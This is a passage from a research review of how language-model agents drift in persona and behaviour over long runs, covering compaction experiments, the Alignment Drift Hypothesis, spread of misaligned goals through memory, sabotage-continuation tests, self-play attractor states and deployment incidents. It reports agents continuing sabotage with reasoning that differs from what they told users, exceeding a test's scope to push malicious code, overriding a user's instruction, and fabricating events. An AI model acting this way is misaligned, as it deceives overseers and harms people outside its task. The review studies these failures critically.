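Chen then had each of three models write summaries for the others. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, from 15 episodes per combination.

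| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. The low rates in the GLM row support the claim about the summariser. But with DeepSeek's summaries the rate varied from 33% to 93% depending on the agent, so the agent's own tendencies clearly mattered once the rule was gone.

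Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, but by only 6 for rules that models follow even without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. A persona is probably more like a company policy, because a model wouldn't normally talk like a pirate once the instruction to do so is gone. Rules decayed when they were in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output, but not when they were in a system prompt that the software kept intact.

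Once compaction drops a rule, the agent has no obvious way to recover it. If each compaction keeps the rule with probability $s$, the rule survives $R$ compactions with probability $s^R$. Even when $s$ is 0.9, this probability falls to 35% after ten compactions and 12% after twenty. Whatever rule the agent began with, its behaviour should eventually level off near that of an agent that never had the rule. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Chen used tight word limits, and looser ones kept more rules. Reinserting the rule word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero.

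Some memory systems go further and keep rewriting their own notes. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, argue that errors then accumulate, because the agent stores a mistake, distorts it further by summarising it, retrieves it and acts on it, and stores the result. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments. One remedy they adopt gives each memory a weight that declines with time:

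$$w = e^{-(\Delta/\eta)^\kappa}$$

where $\Delta$ is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set the speed and shape of the decline. This would clear out notes that nobody uses. But a note that the agent retrieves in every session would keep its full weight, and that is the kind most likely to sustain a drifted persona.

Measurements over hundreds of turns would help to settle how errors accumulate, but the figures in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) come from 847 simulated workflows, not from running agents. The paper reports a median of 73 interactions before detectable drift and a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. Its "observation windows" of up to 18 months are simulated too. Rath also finds that drift accelerates with time, but this follows from how the simulation works and is no evidence about real agents.

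### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Developers also correct agents that go wrong, and the long-run mixture depends on whether these corrections keep up with drift. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned (acting as its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough changes to its parameters or memory, even if developers select for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests.

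The argument resembles the one for rising entropy. Alignment is a very specific condition, so random changes are more likely to lead away from it than towards it. Testing removes only the misaligned systems it can detect, so the rest accumulate.

Clymer and colleagues simulated this with a population of 10,000 agents. Every agent starts aligned, with its own probability of drifting at each step and a fixed label that determines whether its misalignment would be detectable. At each step, some agents drift, and the developers replace the detectable ones with aligned agents whose traits come from the current population.

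Alignment in the simulation falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Agents that drift quickly are soon caught, so the population increasingly consists of slow drifters. After 10 steps, most of the remaining agents take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, more than 20. A simplified calculation gives the same pattern. If aligned agents drift undetected at an average rate of $c/t$ at step $t$, the aligned share $A$ follows

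$$A(t) = A(t_0)\left(\frac{t_0}{t}\right)^{c} \approx A(t_0)\left(1 - c\,\ln\frac{t}{t_0}\right)$$

where the approximation holds while the loss is small. With $c$ at 0.05, halving the aligned share takes about a million times as many steps as have already passed. With $c$ at 0.5 it takes only four times as many. The simulation was similarly sensitive to its starting population. Drift slowed quickly when many agents had drift probabilities near zero, and did much more damage when few did.

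In this model, agents that become undetectably misaligned are never removed and never drift back, so undetectable misalignment is an absorbing state. Unless some agents have no chance of drifting, the aligned share must eventually approach zero, and the logarithm describes only how slowly this happens.

Clymer and colleagues doubt their own hypothesis, partly because of this asymmetry. Hidden misalignment is also a very specific condition, so random changes should disrupt it too. Drift would run mainly toward hidden misalignment only if there were far more ways for a model to be secretly misaligned than aligned, small changes could lead from one to the other without damaging performance, and long training favoured the larger group. Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these claims.

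They also point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, reasons in mostly benign ways. Most of the misalignment they have seen looks like a persona from the training data or a behaviour that training rewarded, rather than a goal that a model arrived at by chance. They guess that either the hypothesis will prove wrong or the process it describes will prove too slow to matter.

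Their own small experiment didn't settle the question. They trained two models further on ordinary instructions and tested whether the models became more willing to break the law to preserve themselves. Llama 3 70B's willingness hardly changed. GPT-4o mini's rose and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

One reader suggested that damaging a model's alignment training would mostly return it to the behaviour it had before that training, which might be incoherent but wouldn't involve new goals. In the conversation experiments, assigned characters faded towards the model's default, which is a milder version of the same pattern. If this is right, random change tends to move a model towards its earlier or default behaviour, and the number of possible misaligned goals matters less.

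### Goals that propagate themselves

Some goals might spread without random change. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that an agent with ambitious long-term goals has a reason to influence later agents, because they can continue its work, while an agent that only wants to finish its current task has no such reason. So if different sessions form different goals, the ambitious ones should be over-represented in what agents write down. In the earlier table's terms, an agent with an ambitious goal would try to lower the chance of correction.

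A later essay, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls these goals "sticky" and says they might spread through traces that agents leave in shared code or on the internet, as happened with the chatbot Grok. More capable agents might also secretly alter other agents' memory files or system prompts. Redwood Research considers this quite unlikely at present, because current models are poor at long-term planning and at hiding what they do. But it thinks spread during deployment is the most plausible way for consistent, deliberate misalignment to arise soon, since pre-release tests would miss a goal that was still rare. Of the five companies whose reports it examined, only Anthropic discussed the risk, in its report on Claude Mythos.

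Critics reply that selection during deployment resembles selection during training and is probably milder, so if training hasn't produced power-seeking goals, text notes are unlikely to. They also expect notes that bring quick results to spread faster than notes that serve a long-term plan, which would make sloppy work or cheating on tests more likely to spread. And it may be very hard to find any short text that turns a well-trained model into a schemer.

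Defenders answer that it is more natural for an agent to think about its future influence in deployment than in training. A deployed agent may return to the same project next week, while work done in training disappears when the exercise ends.

Das and colleagues show that text notes can lead ordinary models to take seriously harmful actions, which the critics might not have expected. But more harmful goals spread less often. When the prompt was explicit, they spread in 48% of runs, compared with 68% for goals that were merely unwanted. The three goals that faded over many sessions were also the most harmful of those tested. Current models seem to recognise ambitious goals in later sessions easily enough to outweigh any extra tendency of those goals to persist. This might change with agents that are better at disguising their notes. The experiment didn't test the central claim that ambitious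 agents write more notes of their own accord, because the researchers' prompts supplied the goals.

Developers can limit the spread without knowing who is right. Redwood Research's suggested countermeasures include periodically deleting stored memory and using a monitor that can't read it. In the earlier example, even if no session corrected the note, wiping the memory every 100 sessions would keep the note's average share at about 5% instead of 100%. The agent would also lose its useful memories.

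### Continuation evaluations

A continuation evaluation gives a model a history in which it appears to have begun misbehaving, and tests whether it continues, corrects or ignores the misbehaviour. The share of time a model spends in a bad state over the long run depends on how often it enters that state, which ordinary evaluations estimate, and how likely it is to stay there, which continuation evaluations estimate.

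UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether four Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. None did so unprompted. When the history already contained the start of a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning didn't match what it told the user.

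If these rates held in every situation, sabotage probably wouldn't build up, because a model that did begin it would usually stop. But 7% is an average, and there could be a few situations in which the model nearly always continues. Sabotage might persist in a rollout that reached one of them.

Models can also sometimes tell that they didn't write the conversation history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text in which the model argued for the opposite choice. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on the method, and never identified its own text as foreign.

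When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of histories containing serious misbehaviour. This figure is harder to interpret because the researchers had no genuine misbehaviour by the same model to compare it with, so the model may simply have been denying bad conduct. Claude Opus 4.6 also disowned most of its own successful work on programming tasks. Models also relied on superficial clues. In one case, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in another model's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its answer.

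A measured continuation rate could be much too low if the model recognises that its history was planted. In an extreme case, where a model recognised 88% of planted histories and corrected all of those, an observed rate of 7% would correspond to 58% for the histories it took to be its own. This case is extreme because models rarely mentioned an insertion unless someone asked, and often went along with one even when they recognised it. Models also abandoned inserted positions without identifying them as foreign, so a model's silence about an insertion doesn't prove that the planted text worked as intended.

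The same problem affects any test that inserts a history written in persona B to see whether the starting point matters. A quick return to persona A might mean that early turns have little lasting influence, or only that the model didn't treat those turns as its own. Wang and colleagues found that a model was less likely to identify an insertion that imitated its own style. Researchers could go further and have the tested model write the history itself, under a system prompt that they later remove. They could also plant the change in a memory note or summary, since these normally come from outside the present conversation.

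## Conversations between models

When two copies of a language model talk with no task and no user, the conversation often ends in a way that is typical of that model. Some pairs end up exchanging thanks and spiritual phrases, while others keep refining a procedure or repeat one line back and forth. This is good evidence that drift has preferred directions. It is weaker evidence of a long-run mixture, because most of these conversations stop after 20 to 60 messages and a different opening message can lead to a different ending.

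### Two copies and no user

In self-play, the software passes each copy's reply to the other as if a user had sent it. Nobody adds anything after the opening, so the rest of the conversation depends only on the model, its prompts and chance. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, the position of a reply depended mainly on the latest user message. In self-play the model also writes that message, so its effect is part of the process we want to measure. The theorem on finite context windows still doesn't fit exactly, because these conversations end long before the window is full.

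Self-play can also give drift a direction. In the persona selection argument, a model's updates on its own replies leave its persona probabilities unchanged on average. But here each copy reads the other's replies as a user's. Warmth that is ordinary in an assistant is unusual in a user, and may invite a warmer answer. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, pass on a similar explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. In the simplest version, the warmth $w$ of each message depends on the one before:

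$$w_{t+1} = a + b\,w_t$$

If $b$ is between 0 and 1, warmth settles at $a/(1-b)$ wherever it starts. If $b$ is above 1, warmth rises until the model has no stronger way to express it. A graph of warmth would level off in both cases.

### Claude Opus 4 and later Claude models

The best-known ending comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company's report on its tests of the model. Anthropic connected two copies with prompts such as "You have complete freedom" and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to profuse gratitude, and later to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages of blank space. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The Waluigi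 conjecture would suggest a turn to hostility instead.

Anthropic describes the frequency of the spiritual ending only as "most." Ko and Geiping apply the figure of over 90% to the whole progression, but in the system card it refers only to the philosophical discussion.

The ending also depended on the copies being unable to stop. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the gratitude stage and before the spiritual one. If two deployed agents can end their conversation, its end would be the absorbing state, and they might spend almost no time in the spiritual stage.

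Claude also reached the spiritual state without self-play or an open-ended prompt. In Anthropic's automated audits, another model gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of these interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended with short Buddhist phrases. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this and had seen no other comparable state.

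Conversations between later Claude models end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Single emoji | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji | 57% |
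| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

No tested model from the 4.5 generation onwards produced the spiritual ending, so a mixture of endings estimated for one version of a model may be useless for the next. These figures are also shares of conversations at turn 30. They equal long-run shares of time only if the mixture has stopped changing by then and individual conversations keep moving among the endings.

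### Other models and other endings

Conversations between models from other companies end in different ways. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 post from the MATS research training programme, describes 30-turn conversations started from five open-ended prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and frameworks. One pair began by discussing climbing and ended by repeating two short remarks about how gyms grade routes. When the system prompt forbade frameworks, versions and decision trees, the copies chatted normally at first, but by turn 22 they had built a branching decision system.

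Conversations by the open model OLMo ended in different ways. Some turned into meditative phrases or endless farewells, while others were still making progress on a subject. At one stage of training, each of the five conversations got stuck repeating two messages word for word. Later training made the conversations more varied.

Models sometimes break out of a loop, though not always for long. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 exchanged several empty messages before one remarked that the silence had become a loop, and they said goodbye. In a conversation between Claude Sonnet and Grok, Sonnet pointed out that they were repeating a pattern, but the two were soon repeating symbols. Someone who read only the final message of each conversation would miss both exits.

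Pairs of different models also get stuck in repetitive loops. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports 25-turn conversations that stayed coherent for several turns. In most of them, the two models then began repeating each other's last output and kept doing so until the end. Some conversations never converged.

### Where debates end up

Ko and Geiping tested whether each model's conversations still end in a characteristic way when the models have a subject to discuss. They had two agents debate each of 20 controversial topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty, for 20 turns. The system prompts told one agent to believe an argument in favour and the other to believe an argument against. Each debate opened with a neutral statement. Some debates were self-play, and others paired different models, in 17 combinations of seven models. An eighth model,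 Claude Opus 4.5, was limited to 10-turn self-play debates because of the cost.

A program converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers representing its meaning. Replies about zoos naturally resemble one another, so Ko and Geiping subtracted the average vector for the topic:

$$x_i = e_i - \bar{e}_{\text{topic}}$$

They then compared endpoints, the vectors of the final replies. Let $W(A)$ be the mean squared distance of model A's endpoints from their own centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ the mean squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The basin separation score compares A with its nearest rival:

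$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

The score can't fall below 1, because $d^2(A,B)$ always equals $W(A)$ plus the mean squared distance from B's endpoints to A's centre. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, so a value above 1 doesn't show that A's endpoints occupy a region of their own, although Ko and Geiping treat it as evidence of this. All eight models scored above 1.

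| Model | Separation score | Spread across topics at the end, relative to turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

Four models score below 2. For each of them, Gemini Flash's endpoints lie closer to the model's centre, on average, than the model's own endpoints do. The centres can still differ, because Gemini's endpoints are tightly packed and the other models' are widely spread. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to other groups. It was 0.07 when Ko and Geiping grouped endpoints by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. The score by model is small but larger than chance would produce, so the model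 influences where a debate ends, though the models' regions overlap a good deal.

If debates on different topics were moving towards the same behaviour, the spread across topics should shrink. It shrank for three models and grew for five. This comparison has two problems. Six models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, presumably because the shared opening statement counts as that turn. The topic also stays in the system prompt, which would keep behaviour different across topics even if the effect of the opening statement faded.

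Two controls strengthen the case for characteristic endings. When Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with two neutral "discussants", the conversations still moved towards different regions for different models. They also repeated selected self-play debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar places. So the regions probably don't result from the assigned conflict or from one unusual run. However, the repeats shared an opening, so they tested the effect of chance but not of the opening.

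### How one model pulls another

Ko and Geiping used the self-play endpoints as reference points for the mixed debates. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the self-play endpoints of two models on a topic, and $m_{A|B}$ the endpoint of A when it debates B. The pull of B on A is

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

which is 0 if A has not moved towards B's endpoint and 1 if it has moved the whole way in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with an average of 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least, with 0.27. Haiku also pulled four of its five partners clearly more than they pulled it. On average, two models' endpoints were 24% closer together than in self-play. The reduction was 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart.

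Some of this pull would appear even if partners had no influence. The self-play endpoint $s_A$ is partly a matter of chance, and the formula measures both A's movement and the direction of B from that same point. If $s_A$ happens to lie unusually far from B, a fresh run of A will probably end closer to B whoever the partner is. Suppose A's endpoints on a topic vary from run to run with variance $\sigma_A^2$ and B's with variance $\sigma_B^2$, and the distance between their averages is $D$. With no influence at all, the expected pull is roughly

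$$\alpha_0 \approx \frac{\sigma_A^2}{D^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

or about 0.33 if all three terms are equal. Ko and Geiping made a correction of this kind for sideways movement, away from the line between the two models, but not for the pull. Repeating each debate many times would supply the missing variances.

The content of the debates suggests that at least some of the influence is real. Another model graded how much each reply commented on the conversation itself. Haiku did this far more than any other model, scoring 0.33 on a 0-to-1 scale, and its partners did it more with Haiku than in self-play.

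The debates as a whole also became friendlier, with average agreement rising from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, on a scale from −1 to 1. Stated opinions changed differently. In questionnaires that Ko and Geiping gave the agents after every turn, Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout, while GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal gradually became more supportive. A persona measure based on manner could therefore level off while the positions an agent defends keep changing.

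A cluster of endpoints at turn 20 would look much the same whether the conversations had settled there, were passing through, or would leave a hundred turns later. In the slower two-state chain described earlier, 99.6% of runs that start in A are in A at turn 20, although the chain spends 17% of its time in B in the long run. Ko and Geiping covered many models and topics with few repeats, which is a good way to find the regions. Measuring the time spent in each region would require much longer debates, a record of how often they leave a region, and some debates that begin inside another model's region.

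### Newer models and the opening message

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the spiritual ending in newer models. They ran five 60-message dialogues between two copies of each of seven models. In the prompt, they told both copies that they were AI agents talking to another AI agent and could explore any topic. The first message was "Hello!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each transcript to one of six phases. In phase 5 the copies converge on spiritual or meditative language, and in phase 6 their messages shrink to a few words or symbols. Lopez-Sola and colleagues count both phases as the spiritual ending.

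Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly remained in earlier phases. In one dialogue, copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth together and then offered to help each other turn it into a PDF. Copies of Grok followed a court case and began message after message with nearly the same words.

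These results are consistent with Anthropic's finding that the spiritual ending had disappeared by the 4.5 generation, because Anthropic's comparison did not include Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku 4.5 mostly avoided the ending in both studies. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran no dialogues with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, the most capable models in their sample, so it is unknown whether those models share the ending.

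To test whether dialogues settle, the researchers plotted the phase's rate of change against the phase. For the four models that reached the ending, the rate fell to nearly zero in phases 5 and 6, which the researchers interpreted as convergence to a stable state. But phase 6 is the top of the scale, so a dialogue that reaches it cannot rise further. The dialogues' failure to return to earlier phases is better evidence of stability. If none of about 20 dialogues left during their last 30 messages, the probability of leaving is probably below 0.5% per message. Dialogues could still return to ordinary conversation after an average of 200 messages.

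The opening message still affected DeepSeek V4 Flash's dialogues after 60 messages. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran three more dialogues with the same system prompt but replaced "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem. None of the three reached the spiritual ending, while all five of the ordinary dialogues did. If the opening had no effect, a split this clean would occur only once in 56 times. This model therefore reached the ending from only some starting points, although the researchers write that models reach it from different ones.

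The dialogues also affected what the models did next. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions on a worldview survey when asked without history, and declined all 42 with its own dialogue in the context. Models that had often answered harmful requests unsafely became safer after a dialogue. The gain was larger after dialogues with the spiritual ending, but the spiritual content may have had little to do with it, because those dialogues came mostly from different models than the others did, and an arithmetic dialogue also made DeepSeek safer.

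### Loops and their long-run average

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied loops in a much simpler process. They had a model paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. In the basic version, the model saw only the latest paraphrase, so the sequence of texts was a Markov chain.

A sentence can be reworded in a great many ways, but the models soon alternated between two similar groups of wordings. Wang and colleagues measured this with

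$$\tau = 1 - \bar{d}_2$$

where $\bar{d}_2$ is the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, on a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1. In English, for example, $\tau$ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing altogether would score 1, so a high $\tau$ doesn't prove that there is a cycle. The additional evidence is that texts two rounds apart were more alike than neighbouring ones.

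The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, chose among four prompts at random or alternated between four models. When they also showed the model the previous paraphrase and required a new one that differed from both texts, it settled into a cycle of three. Their procedure probably made cycles more likely, because in each round the software drew ten candidates and kept the most probable. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the pattern.

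A process that cycles for ever never settles, but it still has a long-run average. Take a chain that always switches:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A run that starts in A is in A at every even turn and in B at every odd turn, so the probability of being in A alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges. But the share of turns spent in A converges to one half. The chain's stationary distribution also gives A a probability of one half, because if half of a large set of runs are in A now, half will be in A after the next turn.

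With ordinary sampling, the rhythm is less strict. If a run switches with probability 0.99 and stays put with probability 0.01, the probability that it is in A after $t$ turns, having started there, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.98)^t$$

The swings around 50% shrink by half about every 34 turns. Until they die out, the timing of measurements affects the result. In the strict cycle, someone who checked only every tenth turn would always find the run in A and estimate A's share at 100%. Measuring at randomly chosen turns avoids this.

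In a conversation between models, a two-message loop can also look like switching when each speaker is only repeating itself. In one OLMo loop, one copy kept denying that it had personal desires and the other kept thanking it for understanding. Each message made up half of all turns, but neither copy changed what it said. Researchers therefore need to record the two speakers separately.

Paraphrase cycles also depend on the starting text. One text about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, settled into a cycle of sentences on that topic. A sentence about something else would settle into a different cycle, with its own long-run average. A persona label might be the same in all of these cycles, and the persona's long-run share would then be the same whatever the starting text.

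## Reports from deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots and agents have reported changes in persona or behavior that lasted for hours, and in some cases for about a day. At least one agent returned to normal by itself. These reports show that such changes happen outside experiments, but they are weak evidence of how often, because odd runs are more likely to be published, operators stop bad runs early, and people who hold long conversations differ from those who hold short ones.

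### Chatbots in long conversations

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which provided the original evidence for the Waluigi conjecture, opened to a limited group of testers in February 2023. In one exchange that Prakash (2023) describes, the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a journalist. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone its designers hadn't intended. A few of these sessions had lasted two hours. Microsoft thought that a very long session confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The second explanation fits Lu and colleagues' later finding about the influence of the latest user message.

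Microsoft soon limited sessions to five turns, each a question and a reply, and cleared the context after every session. It then raised the limit to six turns, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* reported a further increase to eight within weeks. By April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) was calling the problem "conversational drift" and still gave the turn limit as the remedy. Microsoft did not report whether the chatbot ever returned to its original tone within the same session after changing it.

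A cap on session length works best when drift is slow. In the faster two-state chain described earlier, if every session starts in A, a five-turn cap lowers B's share from 17% to 5%, and an eight-turn cap lowers it to 7%. In the slower chain, a five-turn cap lowers the share to below 0.1%. A cap doesn't help when a user provokes the chatbot in the first message.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI doesn't say how many messages this takes, how often it happens or whether the replies recover. The user's messages may also have changed by then, so length may not be the only cause.

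OpenAI said it was strengthening safeguards for long conversations and working on ways to make them hold across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced a further update to help the chatbot notice risk that emerges over time. The Decoder reports OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, more challenging conversations. Because this figure covers hard cases, it can't be used to derive a failure rate for ordinary traffic. Its meaning also depends heavily on whether it applies to conversations or to replies. If 5% of replies failed independently, about 64% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

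### Agents that run for days

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff. It kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context window.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, but there was no such person. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius became irritable and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it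 tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

April Fool's Day seems to have given Claudius a way to drop its human persona. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation, went back to work, and no longer claimed to be a person. The false note apparently helped end the drifted persona, although stored notes can also carry such a persona into later sessions.

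The episode lasted about a day. Anthropic mentions no reset and doesn't know what triggered the change or how Claudius recovered. The system prompt may have contributed, since it described Claudius as a vending machine owner with a home office, though also as a digital agent. Claudius's recovery shows that this persona wasn't an absorbing state, but a single return is not enough to estimate a rate. If such episodes occur at a constant rate, one episode in 30 days is compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from one every five days to one every three years.

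Claudius was instructed to make a profit, but staff talked it into numerous discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes, then offered them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. If so, Claudius drifted from its assigned role toward the model's default behavior, much as models playing assigned characters did in the conversation experiments. But customers' repeated requests for discounts could also explain the relapse.

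Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the experiment's second phase, in which the shop had newer Claude models and an additional agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Staff sometimes arrived to find that Claudius and Cash had chatted all night and moved on to "eternal transcendence". One of the agents' messages gave the duration as 12 hours 47 minutes, a figure Anthropic doesn't confirm. Anthropic compares these conversations with the spiritual ending it had seen in self-play. Here the agents reached the same ending while they had a job, tools and sales targets, and their messages still included revenue figures.

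Because this happened more than once, the agents presumably returned to ordinary business in between. Estimating a long-run mixture requires repeated visits like these, but Anthropic doesn't report how many nights were affected or how long the agents took to recover. Anthropic eventually stopped the behaviour with "more aggressive prompting".

The second phase also shows that a deployment can change while someone is measuring it. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, which was consistent with the assigned goal of making a profit, but Cash also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so some of the fall in discounts may reflect fewer requests. Anthropic kept altering the software throughout, and later brought in journalists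 from the *Wall Street Journal* as new testers. Because the software and the testers both changed, a single set of switching probabilities would not describe the whole period.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. In one run, the user told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. After about an hour of trying, it made the public submission. This may have been a conflict between two instructions rather than drift. A finding more relevant to drift is that OpenAI's models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. This supports the idea that poor recall causes some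 of the change in behavior as runs get longer, though OpenAI gives no figures.

OpenAI paused access, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause the run. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. Microsoft also found in 2023 that its internal testing would not typically include the long sessions that caused trouble.

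### Mistaken beliefs that persisted

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test rather than a public deployment, but the agents had access to the live internet. In July 2026, AISI ran agents 122 times on cybersecurity challenges, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took actions beyond the scope of the test, including some directed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent based on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of that run from AISI's technical report.

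The agent was still pursuing its assigned goal of solving the challenge, but it held mistaken beliefs about its situation. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

The agent's plan survived several compactions. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) relays the technical report's point that this can happen when a summary turns an agent's suspicion that its target is a real person into a false certainty that the target is part of a simulation. Later summaries are then based only on that certainty. In the compaction experiments, agents broke rules that a summary had left out. Here, a summary could also add a false statement that made the agent's plan seem acceptable. Recording only personas and goals could miss this change, since the agent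 might keep the same manner and objective throughout.

When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent persisted. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, so nobody knows whether the agent would have corrected itself. AISI is now tightening its controls on internet access, adding monitoring that works during a run, and checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

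Unlike the other operators, AISI reports how many runs it examined. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of scope (21%), compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with five other models. The task was hard and the conditions were unusual, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that agents in other runs had left online. An ordinary confidence interval would therefore be too narrow.

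Pignati also reports that the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, an average of over 1,700 each, and that AISI has since rescanned about 40,000 earlier runs containing four million messages, an average of about 100 each. Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to go wrong, but the tasks and models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

### Why observed traffic can mislead

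People are more likely to publish unusual conversations than ordinary ones. If one conversation in a thousand goes wrong, and users are a thousand times as likely to share it as an ordinary one, about half of the shared conversations will have gone wrong. Microsoft described its limit on session length as a response to "a handful of cases", although press coverage may have made such behaviour seem common.

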